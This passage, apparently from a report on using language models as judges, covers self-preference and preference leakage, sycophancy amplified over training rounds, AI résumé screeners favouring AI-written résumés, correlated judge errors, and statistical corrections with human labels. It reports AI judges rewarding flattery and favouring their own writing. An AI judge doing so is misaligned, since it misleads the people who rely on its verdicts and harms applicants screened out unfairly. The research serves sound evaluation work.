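Much of that preference is for style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges identified their own students' answers at roughly chance level, so hiding the models' names is unlikely to help, as with direct self-preference.

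All of these models are now old. It is also less clear how much preference leakage has distorted published rankings. Li and colleagues count the chatbot Vicuna among GPT-4's students. Three versions of it ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, which used GPT-4 as its judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three models and the leaderboards differed in many other ways.

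### Whether repeated rounds amplify a bias

Developers update models many times, so a small bias could in theory grow. In the example with the flattering answer, if a second round with the same judge started from the model the first round produced, it would multiply the odds of flattery by 1.65 again. The chance of flattery would rise from 62% to 73%, then to 82% and 88% in the next two rounds. If every round started from the original model, the chance would stay at 62%.

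Experiments by Roe and colleagues fit this prediction. The researchers gave small open models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then trained them over several rounds. In each round, the training data marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. The traits grew stronger under a wide range of settings when each round continued from the previous round's model, and in some runs they became extreme. They mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original model.

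In this experiment, the researchers fixed the preference for the latest model, to imitate users who always like the newest version best, instead of having an AI judge choose the winners. The result shows that a constant preference can amplify a trait, but it is still a prediction that a biased AI judge would do the same over many rounds. A real judge might stop rewarding flattery once it became absurd.

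When Roe and colleagues trained each new model to copy the previous one's text, without using preferences, most traits held steady or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. Some of the amplification in the chat experiments disappeared when the researchers repeated them with new random seeds. A striking rise in superstitious optimism did not recur in any of ten attempts, while a rise in sycophancy recurred in five of ten. Models whose traits did grow through imitation often became incoherent, and one ended up writing mostly lucky emojis. This incoherence would be easy to notice, whereas models trained on preferences often stayed readable.

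Preference leakage also seems to pass from one student model to another without growing. Li and colleagues had a student write the training answers for a second student, which was never trained on the original teacher's text. The leakage score was 19.3% when the two students were trained on the same prompts and 22.3% when the prompts were different, close to the 23.6% for students trained directly on the teacher's answers.

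A runaway loop seems most plausible when the judge is repeatedly replaced with a descendant of a model it had trained, but none of these experiments tested that. Roe and colleagues also cite a proposed loop in which users absorb a model's beliefs and then write text that trains the next model, though their experiments didn't include users.

### Job applicants and AI-written résumés

A judge's bias can also affect people directly, without further training. Some employers use language models to screen résumés, and many applicants use them to write theirs. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a model favours applicants who used it to write their résumés.

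The study used 2,245 real résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. Each of nine language models read a résumé with its opening summary removed and wrote a new summary. The model then compared its summary with the applicant's own and chose the stronger one. The instructions kept the AI summaries to a typical human length.

Xu and colleagues defined self-preference as the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other one. A fair judge would score zero on summaries of equal quality. After a statistical adjustment for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the five larger models scored between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o scored highest, which corresponds to picking its own summary 91% of the time. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored about 12%.

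The adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still tended to choose their own summaries over human-written ones that people had judged better.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. Each run had five candidates, who each appeared twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the model doing the screening. The model picked four of the ten résumés, so an unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average. On average across three models, résumés with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields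 such as agriculture and automotive work.

If "60% more likely" is a ratio, AI-written résumés took about 2.5 of the four places and human-written ones about 1.5. But elsewhere Xu and colleagues use "more likely" for a gap in percentage points. If they mean that here, the advantage would be larger.

Applicants also probably don't need the same model as the employer to benefit. When models chose between their own summaries and another model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When people's judgements were the standard of quality, none of the three models tested showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the general preference for machine-written text that *AI-AI Bias* found in tests with product descriptions. The simulated shortlists can't separate this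 from a model's preference for its own writing, because the screening model wrote every AI summary in them.

The simulation used models from 2024 and involved no real employers. It also gave the models two versions of every candidate, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary applicant pool. But if a screening model has such a preference, an applicant who writes their own résumé could miss an interview without learning why.

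## Correcting AI scores with more judges or with human ratings

An employer who worries that GPT-4o favours its own writing could have several models read each résumé and follow the majority. Alternatively, the employer could have people grade a small calibration sample and use the difference between their grades and the judge's to correct the judge's scores on everything else. The panel of models is cheaper because it needs no human raters.

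### What a vote can cancel

Suppose nine judges each correctly mark 80% of answers as good or bad, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong only if at least five judges are wrong about the same answer, which happens about 2% of the time. But if all nine make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, just like a single judge.

Averaging scores also reduces a bias that only one judge has, but not one that all the judges share. If one of nine judges adds half a point to every answer with bullet points, the average score for those answers rises by less than 0.06 points, but if all nine do, it rises by the full half point.

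In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 exam questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most of them with ten options, the researchers compared 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

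Some of this overlap is harmless, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key has a mistake, good models will all be marked wrong. But models from the same company or with the same design shared more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that builds a panel from each company's best model may therefore get less variety than it expects.

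Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their similarity measure, which works like kappa, shows how much two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They also had nine open models judge, without an answer key, exam answers from 39 models. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had got more of the questions right in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).

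One likely reason is that a judge without an answer key tends to mark an answer as correct when it would make the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues simulated such a judge by grading all the other models against one model's answers. The judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. A panel whose members make the same mistakes as each other will do the same.

### Nine judges worth about two

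Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent judges a real panel is worth. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They answered questions about what follows from a short text, each of which 100 people had also answered, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of those people. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the panel's effective size:

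effective number of judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
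|---|---|---|---|
| What follows from a text, set 1 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| What follows from a text, set 2 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Picking the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Picking the better AI answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair, because a team can't tell which judge is best without human ratings. On the first set, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel was still a better choice than a judge picked at random. Many of the questions were also ambiguous, and some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings that the models share. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 judges on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

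A panel's unanimous answer is also less reliable than it looks. All nine judges agreed on the answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions in the first set, and 9.1% of those 319 answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had more similar errors than any other pair, including the two OpenAI models. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

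Panels do help when one member has an unusual preference, which is why they reduce self-preference. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, without human labels, to move each judge's ratings towards the panel's consensus. The judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the consensus will have it too and their method may reinforce it.

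### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Panels can also fail because all their members are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, a National University of Singapore study, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. The newest models were GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the 14 models, and labelling five of those sets took the team about 200 hours.

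Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could accept nearly everything and still look accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

The researchers then tried to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the figure based on human ratings.

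| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing the data | 4.8 points |
| Veto by any four judges, after repairing the data | 2.8 points |
| Correction fitted to human labels for five models | 1.2 points |

Much of the majority vote's error came from missing verdicts. Nearly 10% of verdicts were missing, usually because a judge had misquoted the feedback or broken the required format. Feedback needed eight votes out of 14 to count as valid, so each missing verdict had the same effect as a vote against it. Matching the misquoted text to the original feedback reduced the missing share to 3.5%.

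The minority veto counts feedback as invalid if at least four judges object. This suits a panel of lenient judges, but the veto is much better at estimating how much feedback is valid overall than at identifying which items are valid. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 925 would be valid. At the average rates the study reports, the veto would wrongly reject 42 of those and wrongly accept 52 of the 75 invalid ones. The resulting estimate would be 93.5% valid instead of 92.5%, which is close only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback drew no objection from any of the 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught it.

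The veto also depends on human labels, because its threshold of four was chosen for working best on the six labelled models. The figure of 2.8 points is therefore probably optimistic for a new model.

The most accurate method used the labels directly. It assumes that each judge accepts a fixed share of valid feedback and a fixed share of invalid feedback, whichever model wrote it. The share that a judge accepts from a model should then be:

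share accepted = share valid × acceptance rate for valid feedback + share invalid × acceptance rate for invalid feedback

With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 such equations and 42 unknowns: one share of valid feedback for each model and two acceptance rates for each judge. A program searches for the values that fit best. Lenient judges grading poor feedback can produce the same figures as strict judges grading good feedback, so the program also needs some human labels. Without any, the error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback reduced it to about the level of the best vote, and labels for five models' feedback reduced it to 1.2 points.

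The correction's 1.2-point error isn't quite comparable with the veto's 2.8. The 1.2 is an average over six tests, each of which fitted the correction to five of the six labelled models and tested it on the sixth, while 2.8 is the veto's worst error on any of the six. The acceptance rates also seem to vary between models. Only 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback was valid, and if the veto had accepted feedback from GPT-4 at its average rates, it would have overrated the model by about 5 points. That is nearly twice its largest actual error, so the judges must have treated GPT-4's feedback differently from the rest.

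### Correcting a pass rate

The same reasoning works for one judge and one model. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a chatbot's outputs. From a calibration sample, the team knows that it passes 95% of the outputs people consider good and 40% of those they consider bad. If *p* is the true share of good outputs, then

0.95 × p + 0.40 × (1 − p) = 0.80

p = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.727

So the true pass rate is 72.7%, about 7 points below the judge's figure. In 1,000 outputs, the verdicts would look like this:

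| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 691 | 36 | 727 |
| Bad | 109 | 164 | 273 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. It doesn't require the sample to have the same mix of good and bad outputs as the full set. If bad outputs are rare, a team can collect extra ones to measure how often the judge passes them, as long as they are typical bad outputs.

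The drawback is that dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles any error in the judge's measured pass rate. A judge like those in the Singapore study, which passes 96% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones, would have a divisor of 0.21, so an error of one percentage point would become nearly five.

The two rates are also uncertain. If the team estimated both from 200 randomly chosen outputs, only about 55 of those would be bad, and the corrected pass rate would have a standard error of about 4.1 points. (The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.) Using the share of the 200 that people called good as the estimate would give a standard error of 3.1 points. The correction is less precise here because it uses the sample only to estimate the judge's two rates, and not to estimate the chatbot's pass rate directly.

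Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, avoid this waste by using all the human and AI verdicts to estimate the chatbot's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They also restrict the judge's error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This can slightly bias the estimate but makes it steadier. Their method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't split the outputs into groups, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

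### Prediction-powered inference

A simpler method ignores the two error rates and corrects the average directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many cheap predictions from a machine-learning system. With an AI judge, the estimate is:

estimate = judge's average on all the outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the calibration sample

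Suppose the judge grades 10,000 outputs from the same chatbot, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and passes 80%. People and the judge both grade another 200, chosen at random. A typical sample would contain about 22 bad outputs that the judge passed and seven good ones that it failed. People's scores therefore average about 7.3 percentage points lower than the judge's, and the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 80 − 7.3 = 72.7%.

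The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the sample measures the bias and the formula subtracts it. A good judge only makes it more precise. The standard error depends on how much the differences between human and judge vary, and to a small extent on how much the judge's own scores vary:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the judge's scores / 10,000) = √(0.140 / 200 + 0.160 / 10,000) ≈ 2.7 points

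The human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.198 / 200), or about 3.1 points. People would have to grade about 277 outputs to reach 2.7 points without the judge, so the 10,000 AI verdicts have saved the team about 77 human ones.

A tuned version does somewhat better by giving the judge less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes it with a multiplier, λ:

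estimate = λ × judge's average on all the outputs + average of (human score − λ × judge's score) on the calibration sample

Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge's scores out of the formula, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value depends on how closely the judge's scores follow people's. Here the best value is about 0.67, and the 200 labels then give an estimate as precise as about 316 labels would without the judge.

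Tuning matters most when the judge is poor. Suppose 92.5% of a model's outputs are good, and the judge passes 96% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones, much like the judges in Singapore. With the original method, combining the judge's scores with 200 human labels would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 148 human labels alone, so the team would be better off ignoring the judge. With tuning, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 212 human labels. The judge would save almost no human effort, even though it would agree with people 91% of the time.

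### The limit on what a judge can save

More AI verdicts don't help much beyond a certain point. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge can multiply the value of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the chatbot example ρ² is 0.375, which gives a limit of 1.6. Even if the judge graded a billion outputs, the 200 labels would never do the work of more than 320.

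Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better at its task than the model it grades. More precisely, the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are good. In that case ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels.

An example shows why. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers are good, and two judges each agree with people on 900 of them.

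| | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | Judge's pass rate | Most that 200 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 100 | 80% | 360 |
| Judge B | 50 | 50 | 90% | 249 |

Each judge makes as many mistakes as the model does, so the team can learn only a limited amount from its verdicts about where the model went wrong. Judge A is the more useful of the two because it catches every bad answer, and although its pass rate is ten points too low, the team can correct for a consistent error. Judge B's pass rate is right, but the team can't know that without checking it against human ratings.

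The theorem applies only when people label a random sample, each score is either 0 or 1, and the correction is right on average for any judge. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the tuned version of prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a probability instead of a firm verdict. The limit also loosens as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the human labels could at best be worth four times as many labels.

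So the theorem doesn't rule out large savings when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong judge grades a small model. It applies most clearly when a new model may be better than any available judge, which is also when developers most want to know how good the model is.

In practice the savings were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for exam questions and for the MT-Bench comparisons, using GPT-4 and other judges of the time. On MT-Bench the gain stayed below a factor of two for all six models. On the exam questions it was often well below two, and with firm verdicts it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Earlier studies they reviewed rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

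Doubling the effective number of expert ratings is still useful when the raters are doctors, whose ratings are expensive. But a team that replaces 5,000 expert ratings with 50 and a good correction will usually get an estimate too imprecise to distinguish two similar models.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Researchers can instead test whether the judge is good enough to use without a correction. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 outputs. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares how closely the judge and that rater match the others' verdicts. The test gives the judge some allowance for being cheaper and faster. If the judge passes, researchers can argue that using it is at least as good a choice as recruiting another person.

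The test gives a yes-or-no answer, which a kappa of 0.6 doesn't. It also produces an easily interpreted figure, the probability that the judge's verdict on an output is at least as good as a randomly chosen rater's.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, each with four kinds of prompt, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open models, and worked examples in the prompt generally helped. With 24 combinations to choose from, some may have passed by luck, so a team that tries many prompts should retest the one it chooses on new outputs.

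The result depends on who the raters are, as with any measure of agreement. Even a judge that outperforms every individual rater can distort an average if its mistakes tend to go in the same direction. Calderon and colleagues suggest that researchers can rely on a judge's labels once it has passed the test. That seems reasonable for labelling individual items, but for comparing two models it would be safer to correct the judge's averages as well.

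### Choosing which outputs people grade

All these methods are simplest with a random sample, but a random sample of 100 can easily contain too few of the outputs that matter. One solution is to group the outputs and sample from each group. Shen and colleagues grouped outputs by how confident the judge was, since its error rates are likely to differ between clear and doubtful cases. They either gave each group human labels in proportion to its size or assigned more to groups where the labels were harder to predict. Estimating the judge's error rates separately in each group reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

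A team that samples some groups more heavily has to correct for this when it calculates the average. In the chatbot example, people might grade 100 outputs that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. They would find about 86 good outputs in the first group and 18 in the second. Adding these up gives 104 out of 200, or 52%, which is far too low because failed outputs make up half the sample but only a fifth of the full set. Weighting each group by its share of the full set gives 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 18% = 72.4%, which matches the true rate apart from rounding.

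*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) chooses outputs for a different purpose, to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. Other AI models first score all the outputs, and the method calculates how well the judge's scores correlate with theirs. It then draws 20 random samples of the outputs and picks the one whose correlation is closest to that of the full set. People grade only the outputs in that sample.

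In tests with judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Unell and colleagues' method produced estimates with 18.7% less error on average than estimates from a single random sample. It needed about a third fewer human labels for the same accuracy. They put the saving on one medical dataset at about $1,040. The gain was smaller when they only wanted to know whether a judge was above a required standard, and the method beat random selection in 65% of those comparisons.

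The method relies on AI models to show which samples are typical. If the judge and the other models all miss the same kind of error, a sample can look typical of the full set while containing hardly any outputs with that error. A sample chosen this way also doesn't guarantee an estimate that is right on average, as a random sample does. Unell and colleagues accept this because an unbiased estimate from very few labels can be too imprecise to be useful.

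### When the calibration sample misleads

A calibration sample can only correct errors that it contains. If people grade only short English answers because those are quickest to read, the sample may show that the judge is 2 points too generous when it is 7 points too generous overall. The team would then report 78% instead of 72.7%, with a margin of error that doesn't account for the missing languages and long answers. Collecting more labels of the same kind would shrink the margin of error without correcting the mistake.

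Samples also go out of date. Suppose the developer releases a new version of the chatbot whose bad answers are more convincing, so the judge passes 60% of them instead of 40%. If the judge's overall pass rate is still 80%, the old correction still gives 72.7%. The true rate has dropped to (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 57.1%, but the judge's scores would not show this.

This is especially likely if the developer trained the new version on the judge's scores. A new version of the judge, a change to its prompt or a shift in what users ask can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues advise checking each combination of judge and model against correct answers, rather than assuming that a judge's error rates carry over from one model to the next. A team that compares 20 models would then need 20 calibration samples, which raises the cost of collecting correct answers under the limit that Dorner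 and colleagues proved.

Human labels can also be anchored if the raters see the judge's verdicts before giving their own. Suppose the raters in the chatbot example accept half of the judge's mistakes. The measured difference between people and the judge falls from 7.3 points to 3.6, and the corrected pass rate is 76.4%. The standard error also falls, from 2.7 points to 1.9, because people and the judge disagree less often. The estimate is therefore less accurate but looks more precise. No formula can correct this afterwards, because the labels don't record what the raters would have thought on their own.

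## Where to place human reviewers in an evaluation pipeline

A team has to decide in advance when people will review outputs and what they will be shown, because anchored ratings can't be corrected later. Human review is useful at five points, and reviewers catch different problems at each.

| When people act | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | Failures they can foresee | New kinds of failure, and criteria the judge misreads |
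| Rating blind before release | Biases that affect many outputs | Rare faults, and faults that appear only in real use |
| Deciding doubtful cases | Errors in low-confidence verdicts | Errors in confident verdicts |
| Auditing verdicts at random | Errors in confident verdicts | Very rare faults |
| Rechecking after a change | Shifts in the judge's standards or the model's mistakes | Changes that nobody noticed |

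### Writing the criteria

The most effective use of an expert's time is writing criteria, which an AI judge can then apply to any number of outputs, as in OpenAI's medical test HealthBench.

A sensible-sounding criterion can work badly. MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use, has AI judges that check those products' responses for problems such as factual errors and excessive praise. A data scientist who used to be a classroom teacher led the judges' development. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rubric for excessive praise originally failed any response with three or more phrases of praise close together, so the judge flagged useful feedback such as "Your paragraph correctly identifies both causes; let's sharpen the second". The new rubric fails a response only if the praise is clearly excessive and dominates the response.

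The team reviewed existing flags before rewriting the rubrics. People who write criteria but never read the verdicts can't tell when a judge applies a rule differently from how they meant it.

Criteria also can't cover failures nobody has foreseen. MagicSchool tried to catch these with five broad judges, which checked whether a response followed the instructions in a conversation. Even the best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of test cases, too many to be useful. Rohlfs and colleagues now think it is better to build a separate judge for each of the most important instructions. That should make the judges more accurate, but it leaves unexpected failures to people, who often don't know what they object to until they see it.

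### Blind rating before release

Before a release, people can grade a random sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model wrote each one. This is a good way to find a bias that affects many outputs, such as a preference for long answers. The team can also use the ratings as the calibration sample for correcting the judge's scores. Raters can read the judge's comments afterwards, as long as the team keeps their first ratings.

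Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide for developers, recommends checking a judge against 30 to 50 outputs that people have rated. Google's *Build an expert judge* adds that 30 good labels from a specialist are "infinitely better" than 300 from non-experts. That is an exaggeration, but SummEval supports the general point, since more ratings from its crowdworkers would not have helped much in identifying the best summarisation system.

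Expertise can't make up for a very small sample. If a judge agrees with an expert on 45 of 50 outputs, its true rate of agreement could be from about 78% to 97%. A fault that affects 1% of outputs has only a 39% chance of appearing in the sample. So 50 outputs are enough to show that a judge is bad, but not to show that it can separate two similar models or catch rare faults.

Blind rating before release also misses whatever the test questions don't cover. Users will ask things the team never thought of, and some faults may appear only late in a long conversation.

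### Sending doubtful cases to people

After release, there are usually too many outputs for people to read. One option, called escalation, is to let the judge decide the clear cases and pass on the doubtful ones. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a way to do this with a guarantee about how often the remaining verdicts will agree with people. Their judges, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, compared pairs of answers.

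The method needs a measure of the judge's confidence. Asking the judge how sure it is works poorly, because judges overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues instead ran each comparison several times, usually five, with different examples of human preferences in the prompt each time, and averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each answer. If the judge's choice changes with the examples, the average is close to 50%, which indicates low confidence.

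The next step is to choose a threshold, the lowest confidence at which the team will accept a verdict. This requires a calibration sample, typically 500 comparisons that people have also judged. The team starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in small steps. At each step, it measures how often the accepted verdicts differ from people's and adds a margin for chance, which gives an upper limit on the disagreement rate. It stops before that limit exceeds the rate it will tolerate.

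Suppose a team will tolerate 15% disagreement and gets these results for two of the thresholds:

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted, out of 500 | Disagreements with people | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 300 | 36 (12.0%) | 14.8% |
| 0.85 | 340 | 45 (13.2%) | 15.9% |

At 0.85 the observed rate is still below 15%, but its upper limit is not, so the team uses 0.90. The judge then decides about 60% of comparisons and leaves the other 40% undecided.

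The procedure guarantees that the accepted verdicts will agree with people at least 85% of the time. This guarantee can fail if the calibration sample is unusual, but with the margin that Jung and colleagues used, that should happen for no more than 10% of samples. They ran the procedure 1,000 times on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and 91% of the runs met the 85% target. The judges decided 63% of the comparisons. When the researchers left out the margin and used GPT-4 Turbo alone, only 54% of runs met the target.

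This study sent doubtful cases to stronger models rather than to people. Mistral 7B judged first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 Turbo. If none was confident enough, the comparison stayed undecided. The undecided cases could be passed to people, but this would be expensive because a person would have to judge 37% of the comparisons.

People also find it harder to agree on the comparisons that the judges leave undecided. In a related test with a target of 90%, an average of 82% of raters chose the majority's answer in these comparisons, compared with 90% in the ones that the judges decided. The confidence measure therefore identifies debatable cases, but a single reviewer may not be enough to settle them.

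The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are a random sample of those the judge will face. Jung and colleagues mildly violated this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. More than 90% of runs still met the target, though the judges decided slightly fewer cases. Both sets of answers came from the same collection of conversations, so the result doesn't show that a threshold set on everyday questions would work for legal advice.

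The guarantee also covers only the average. If 5% of the accepted verdicts concern answers in Bengali, the judge could be wrong about every one of them and still agree with people 85% of the time overall.

### Auditing confident verdicts

Under escalation, nobody checks the judges' confident verdicts. At the rates above, the judges would decide 6,320 of 10,000 comparisons, and the guarantee would allow them to disagree with people on 948 of those. If these errors mostly favour one model, they will distort a ranking even though the guarantee holds.

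Some judges, like Gemini 3 Flash in the German medical study, also give almost no sign of doubt. Disagreement between judges is another possible signal. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes sending a case to a person whenever specialised judges give it very different scores. Dussert left testing this idea for later work, and the four small models in the study matched the annotated answers only 52% to 69% of the time. Disagreement also can't reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

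To find confident errors, people have to grade a random sample that includes the verdicts nobody doubts, and they have to grade it blind to avoid anchoring. If a fault affects 1% of outputs, each audited output has a 99% chance of not having it, so

chance that 300 audits include at least one case = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 100 of 10,000 answers, and the judge passes all 100 with high confidence because it has learned the same wrong dose. Reviewers could read all 2,000 answers that the judge scored with low confidence and find none of these errors. A random sample of 300 from the full 10,000 would contain three of them on average.

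An auditor still has to notice the fault. If auditors recognise it only half the time, the chance of finding it falls to 78%, and raising that chance back to 95% takes about 600 audits. Rarer faults also require many more audits. If a fault occurs in one output in 1,000, 300 audits have only a 26% chance of including a case, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 audits.

An audit that finds no faults can still miss rare ones. If auditors who would recognise a dangerous dose check 300 answers and find none, the team can be 95% confident that dangerous doses occur in no more than about 1% of answers. For a service that gives a million answers a month, that could still mean 10,000 dangerous answers. When a fault is rare and serious, the team has to look for it deliberately, for example by sampling more answers about medication or by writing test cases that contain the fault.

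### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool's AI judges created a problem for its reviewers by flagging far too much. Each of the 21 judges the company recalibrated checks for one kind of failure and returns pass or fail. Analysts review the failures to decide whether a product needs to change, while a separate system handles dangerous messages in real time. Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second AI judge re-examined those failures and did not confirm 94% of them.

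False alarms easily outnumber real failures when failures are rare. If ten responses in 10,000 are bad, a judge that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 100 false alarms, and only about 9% of the responses it flags will be bad.

Rohlfs and colleagues rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear failures count, and they chose a model for each judge, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4. For 16 of the judges, they also began repeating the evaluation up to five times, and a response now enters the main queue only if it fails every run. They compared the old and new judges on 2,482 test cases.

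| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among the flags | 24 | 43 |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision (share of flags that were real) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False flags fell by 99%, and the judges found more real failures than before. The team also tested the judges on 570 examples of serious failures, such as a mishandled crisis or a discriminatory response. After the changes, all 21 judges caught every example in their own sets, including the eight that had previously missed some.

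This is strong evidence that the changes reduced the analysts' workload, but weaker evidence that the judges catch important failures. Both sets of test cases were synthetic, and the team had designed the serious failures to be unmistakable. The smallest set had 12 examples, and a judge that catches all 12 could still miss about a quarter of such failures. The team also used the same 2,482 cases to choose the new settings, so the judges may do worse on new material.

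The precision figures also have problems. The team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier flags but checked all 88 later ones by hand. Of the 43 real failures, 30 were malformed or cut-off responses, which are easy to recognise. Only 13 of the other 58 flags (22%) were real failures.

Requiring every run to agree before flagging a response also means that more bad responses are missed. Suppose a judge fails a good response 30% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, and the runs are independent. With five runs, it flags only 0.2% of the good responses, but only 33% of the bad ones. Repetition does not correct a consistent bias.

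MagicSchool keeps a record of responses that fail some runs and pass others, but gives them lower priority. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this for a queue that guides product decisions and say it would not suit front-line moderation. They didn't measure how many moderate failures the new judges miss in real use. Blind audits of a random sample of responses that passed would give an estimate.

### Rechecking after a change

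When a supplier upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's judge of factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The responses hadn't become worse, but the team had to work hard to confirm that.

A fixed set of human-graded outputs makes it much quicker to compare an old judge with a new one. The team runs both judges on the same outputs, so any consistent difference must come from the judge. The team can then use the human grades to see which judge is closer to people's judgement. The set has to be fairly large, because with only 50 outputs, a different verdict on one of them changes the pass rate by two points.

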